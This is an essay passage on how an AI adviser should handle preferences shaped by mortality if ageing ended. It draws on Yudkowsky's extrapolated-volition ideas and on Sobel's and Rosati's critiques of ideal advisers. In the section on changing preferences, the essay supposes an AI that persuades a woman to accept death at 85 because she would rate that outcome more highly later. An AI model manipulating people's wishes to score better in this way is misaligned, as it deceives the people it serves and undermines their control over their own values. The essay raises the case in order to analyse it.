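Yudkowsky would not want the AI to treat ageing as fixed. He calls a world in which people weaken and die with age the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer. But if the AI could end ageing, it would be asking people about their lifespans, and it would have to assume some lifespan before it asked, which can determine their answer. In Bostrom's model, people who age should wait about nine years before launching a superintelligence, while ageless people with the same values should wait 88. At the death rate Bostrom uses, about 89% of the people alive now would die during an 88-year wait.

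One of Yudkowsky's safeguards could make this mistake worse. He uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, ranging from wishes she would readily agree with to ones she would find incomprehensible. He suggests that as distance grows, instructions to do something should lose force much faster than warnings not to. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should stop them destroying existing cheesecake. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building such rules in from the start, because they could make the programmers' early mistakes hard to correct. Such rules also work only when doing nothing is safe. If an ageless adviser warned people to wait, some would die during the delay, and the rule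 would give that warning extra force.

### Advice from someone who has lived a thousand years

Philosophers had already examined a similar idea. According to ideal adviser theories, what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed and rational version of her would advise her to want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains why these theories rely on the adviser's advice rather than the adviser's desires. For example, someone who wants to see a film needs to look up when it starts, but her adviser already knows and so has no reason to want to look it up.

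In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to such advisers, and all of them become more serious as the adviser gets older. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible advisers, and they may disagree. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers a reply based on an idea of Bostrom's, in which versions of the person from different times and possible lives vote and trade in a parliament. But someone has to decide how to allocate the seats. If the AI gave one seat to the woman at each age from 30 to 1,029, only 55 of the 1,000 members would be under 85. If she was going to die at 85, most of the votes would belong to selves she would never become.

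Sobel also argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. An adviser might avoid this problem by living each life with no memory of the others and then recovering all the memories at once. But she would then look back on each life from a very different point of view, and Sobel suspected the process might drive her mad.

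Sobel's later paper *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) suggests a partial remedy. It compares informed choice to a careful tasting of ice cream, in which people clean their palates and try the flavours in different orders, so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the result. An AI could likewise simulate a woman's possible lives in different orders and trust only the verdicts that stayed the same. But ten lives can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and a first century spent raising children may permanently change what she cares about, so its influence could not be cleared away before the next life. A simulation detailed enough to give her verdict might also be a person, in which case switching it off would kill that person.

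Sobel's last objection is that an adviser who has lived a far better life might conclude that an ordinary person would be better off dead. An adviser aged 1,000 might see 25 remaining years as hardly worth having, although a woman of 60 would be glad of them. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* attributes this error to people feeling losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. The AI could avoid it by asking how the woman would feel living those years, instead of how the adviser would feel about having so few left. Another comment points out that the adviser should want to raise her to its own level, not to kill her, but this helps only if the AI can lengthen her life.

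The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, compares this to someone who hates chocolate being told that an imaginary self who loves it wants her to order chocolate pie. Rosati also doubted that the adviser could exist. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn indifference, the adviser would need to be able to become either kind of person, and might then have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her arguments do not apply to a more modest adviser who knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing.

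Beaulieu's 1997 master's thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, gives another reply, which is that people's ideals about who they want to become are already part of what motivates them. If a woman hopes to become more patient, a more patient adviser's judgment may represent her better than her present impatience does. But few people have ideals about who they want to be at age 1,000.

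*Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's 1994 argument, points out that the argument requires an adviser who is never wrong, which is more than anyone expects of ordinary judgement. This supports extrapolation, since an AI needs only good guesses about what people want, not a definition of what is good for them. The support is weaker for extrapolating over 1,000 years than over one, because errors build up and nobody can yet check them.

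Sobel's reason for consulting informed desires is a better guide to how far an AI should go. Even if people's desires are what make things good for them, Sobel thinks it makes sense to correct those desires, because information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. He might have no desire for pineapple only because he has never tasted it. By this reasoning, an AI should tell the woman of 30 as much as it can about what a long life would be like. This does not justify imagining a woman with different tastes and obeying her instead.

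### Keeping preferences as they are

Suppose an AI advises two women and manages their money. One is 30 and has stopped ageing, and the other is 60 and will die at 85. The AI could keep acting on their current preferences, remove the influence of mortality from those preferences, base its advice partly on how long each woman will live, or leave the decision to people who have lived much longer.

If the AI kept their preferences fixed, it would give good advice to the older woman but not to the younger one. Suppose the younger woman used to discount future money by 1% a year, half of that because she might die, and her yearly risk of death has fallen to 0.05% because she no longer ages. She would now spend $500 to receive $1,000 in 100 years, but the AI would still refuse the deal. It would also press her to have children by 35, even if she now stayed fertile, and to hand her charity to a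 successor at 65, although she could run it for centuries.

The AI would also expect her to be as brave as before. If she used to be willing to take a 1-in-50 risk of death to pull a stranger's child from a river, that risk shortened her life by about one year on average. The same risk would now shorten it by 40 years. She might still think the rescue worth it, but the AI would assume she did without checking whether her reasons still supported it.

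### Removing the effect of mortality

An AI that ignored mortality would do the 60-year-old great harm. Suppose she has $500,000 to live on and will live another 25 years. Leaving interest aside, she can spend $20,000 a year. An AI that planned for 1,000 years would let her spend $500 a year, and she would die with $487,500 left. It would not treat writing a will or making peace with her sister as urgent. It might tell her daughter, who is also ageing, that she could wait until 60 to have children.

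The ageless woman would also do badly, because she can still die. If she had no will or successor, one road accident could end her charity. If she were otherwise perfectly patient, the AI would never let her open a bottle of wine that kept improving.

Removing mortality from courage makes even less sense. Without the danger of death, someone who rescues another person from a river risks only cold and perhaps some bruises. An AI that reasoned this way might think anyone who hesitated on the bank was foolish and see little to admire in anyone who jumped in.

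This policy also assumes that mortality added a separate part to each value, which the AI could remove. People's choices do not reveal which part that is, and the fact that it came from mortality does not make it a mistake. For example, a woman may have started to care about a town's distant future because she thought about her own death. If the AI removed that concern, it would stop paying for the town's flood wall.

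The AI might be able to use evolutionary psychology to decide what to remove. It could start from a scientific account of why people have the values they do, and use that account to predict when those values will mislead them, such as in conditions very different from those in which people evolved. A life of 1,000 years would be one such condition. Researchers can test claims about evolution, though often with difficulty, which gives this proposal a clear advantage over consulting imaginary advisers.

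But evolved feelings rank only some outcomes. They lead people to condemn killing everyone and to favour fairness, but they offer little guidance on whether a marriage should last 300 years, so very different sets of preferences could fit them equally well. The science is also weak on impatience and the timing of births, where the AI would need it most.

People may refuse to judge their values by genetic benefit. Someone who thinks that any sentient creature's suffering matters will probably still think so after learning that her concern does nothing for her genes. Evolutionary psychology could help an AI predict which feelings will last once people stop ageing, but it cannot establish which of them the AI should ignore.

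### Making advice depend on lifespan

The AI could instead store each preference together with the conditions it depends on. For the ageless woman, it would replace a fixed discount rate of 1% with

discount rate = 0.5% + λ

where λ is her yearly risk of death. This gives the right answer both before and after she stops ageing. It could treat her other plans in the same way. She has about a 90% chance of living another 200 years, so it would advise her to run her charity herself and name a successor in case she died.

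Other people's lifespans matter as well. If the woman's mother is 58 now and dies at 85, a child born when the woman is 60 will never meet its grandmother. An AI that considered only the woman's own fertility might tell her to wait, and she might regret it.

The AI must also use the lifespan each woman really faces, which can be very different from the average. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a treatment will give the 60-year-old another 1,000 years. Her life expectancy is then 220 years, but she will not live 220 years in either case. A budget based on that average would give her about $2,300 a year, which would keep her poor for the rest of her life if the treatment failed. She should spend nearly as much as someone who is certain to die at 85, because if the treatment worked she would have centuries to earn more.

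The main weakness of this policy is that nobody has observed the preferences of people who live for centuries. Two formulas can nearly agree over ordinary lifespans and differ widely beyond them. If the value of a life is proportional to its length, 50 more years are worth twice as much as 25. If it is proportional to length raised to the power of 0.74, as in the estimate Bostrom used, they are worth 1.7 times as much. Survey data might not be precise enough to distinguish the two. But 2,500 years are worth 50 times as much as 50 years under the first formula, and only 18 times as much under the second. The AI's advice about dangerous rescues would depend heavily on which formula it used.

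Some preferences would also change more slowly than the facts. The woman could revise her pension on the day she stopped ageing, yet still feel at 36 that she was late in having children. And people may admire a rescuer partly because she does not stop to work out how many years she could lose. An adviser that recalculated the acceptable risk after every medical advance might do so correctly and still give advice the woman found offensive.

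### Leaving the matter to people who live longer

People who had lived for centuries could say what they wanted, so nobody today would have to guess. Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to let people today overrule them. Much about America in 2000 would have horrified an American from 1800, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future and approve or reject it. But he expects any future, however good, to contain something that would horrify people now.

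A woman who will die at 85 cannot wait to learn what people value after living much longer. Even if a treatment worked tomorrow on a healthy woman of 90, she would not turn 200 for another 110 years. By then, every woman who is ageing today would be past her fertile years, and governments would already have had to choose discount rates for dams and decide how much to spend on the treatment itself.

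The survivors would be a biased sample too. Suppose half of a group of ageless people attempt a rescue every 20 years, with a 2% risk of death each time, and the other half never do. After 1,000 years, the rescuers would make up only about 27% of the people still alive, even if nobody had changed their mind about courage. Anyone who had become bored and chosen to die would also be missing. The survivors might sincerely report that people grow cautious and contented over the centuries, even if the group had changed only because many of its brave or bored members had died.

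Long-lived people would have a personal stake in their decisions about parenthood and legacy. In a crowded world, they would decide whether anyone else could be born. They would also decide how far to respect the wishes of the dead, though they might not expect to need that respect themselves for centuries.

Of the four policies, only advice that depends on lifespan suits both women, and it works best where they can explain their reasons, as with savings. In other cases, an AI could follow a rule that Yudkowsky proposes for people, though not for superintelligences. He thinks a helpful friend should not act on someone's extrapolated wishes beyond the point where she would readily agree. If an AI thinks a woman who understood her prospects would want to postpone having children, it can explain those prospects and ask whether she wants to wait.

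### When helping people changes what they want

An AI that can lengthen people's lives can also change the preferences by which they judge it. This is a serious problem for the instruction "do what I want", because the AI might do best by making people want things that are easy to provide. Researchers often argue that a capable AI would refuse to change its own goal, since doing so would make it worse at achieving its current one. This would not protect people's preferences, because the goal of satisfying their wishes stays the same when the wishes change.

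Suppose an AI can either develop a treatment for ageing or persuade a woman that 85 years are enough. Today she would rate the treatment 9 out of 10 and the persuasion 3. She would rate her life 8 after the treatment, because she would have more to worry about losing, and 10 after the persuasion. The AI would therefore do best to persuade her if its score depended on her later ratings, and to develop the treatment if it depended on her present ones.

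Relying on present ratings also has a drawback. At 60 she might rate making new friends only 3, because she expects to have little time to get to know them. An AI that used that rating forever would never introduce her to anyone, even though she might be delighted by new friends once she had centuries to live.

Forbidding the AI to influence people would not work either. Ending ageing would change people's preferences, and withholding a treatment it could provide would keep them living with the preferences of people who expect to die. Its designers could not solve this by finding a baseline of uninfluenced preferences, because every baseline reflects the death rates of the people it comes from. Preferences formed in a foraging band would reflect a yearly risk of death above 1%, and bands differed widely in their customs. Preferences from just before superintelligence would reflect today's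 lifespans and come from people who had hardly thought about the choices that followed.

Averaging preferences over time would only delay the change. If ageless people's discount rate fell suddenly from 1% to 0.55%, an AI using a 50-year average of their rate would apply about 0.78% after 25 years and 0.55% after 50.

Yudkowsky recognized a version of this problem in 2004. The AI he proposed would predict what people will value, but its own actions would be among the main causes of those values, so the calculation could become circular. He had not yet decided how to prevent this. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Tarleton explained in 2010 that the intention was to extrapolate people's wishes once and then act on the result. That would avoid the circularity, but the AI would be consulting people who expect to die, just before many of them stopped expecting it. It would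 consult them again only if they thought to ask for that.

A commenter on the same article suggests first choosing the criteria for a good life, such as longevity, happiness and having children, and then using them to compare possible lives. Someone else replies that anyone who already had well-defined criteria would not need the rest of the exercise.

People might also approve of each change to their values and still reject the result. Suppose that every 50 years a woman agrees to changes that preserve 95% of what she cares about. After 1,000 years she would have kept about 36% of her original values, and after 2,500 years about 8%. Today, changes that large take many generations, so nobody lives through all of them. An ageless woman could compare her values with those in her old letters, but she would judge the letters by her new values.

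Some critics of this worry argue that a capable, well-meaning AI would also see the danger and would not simply follow whatever people wanted at each moment. That may be true, but only if its designers had already given it a better goal than satisfying people's current wishes, and such a goal is what they were trying to find.

Others separate the things people want for their own sake from the things they want as means. They argue that new facts should change only the means, so an AI could safely lock in the ends. This works well for reasoned dependence. The woman's deadline of 35 was a means, so she can drop it and still want children. It works less well for preferences that come from selection or a dangerous childhood, because people often cannot tell whether those preferences are ends or means. Locking in a wish to be remembered, for example, would serve a woman who wants this for its own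 sake, but not one who wants it only because it makes dying easier to bear.

The AI could give people some protection by asking them about a change both before and after it happens, and distrusting any change they approve of only afterward. This test would rule out persuading a woman that 85 years are enough and would allow the treatment, although it would also make the AI wary of introducing her to new friends. But if she refuses the treatment and dies at 85, the AI cannot use the test to judge whether she was right, because she will never learn how she would have felt about living longer.
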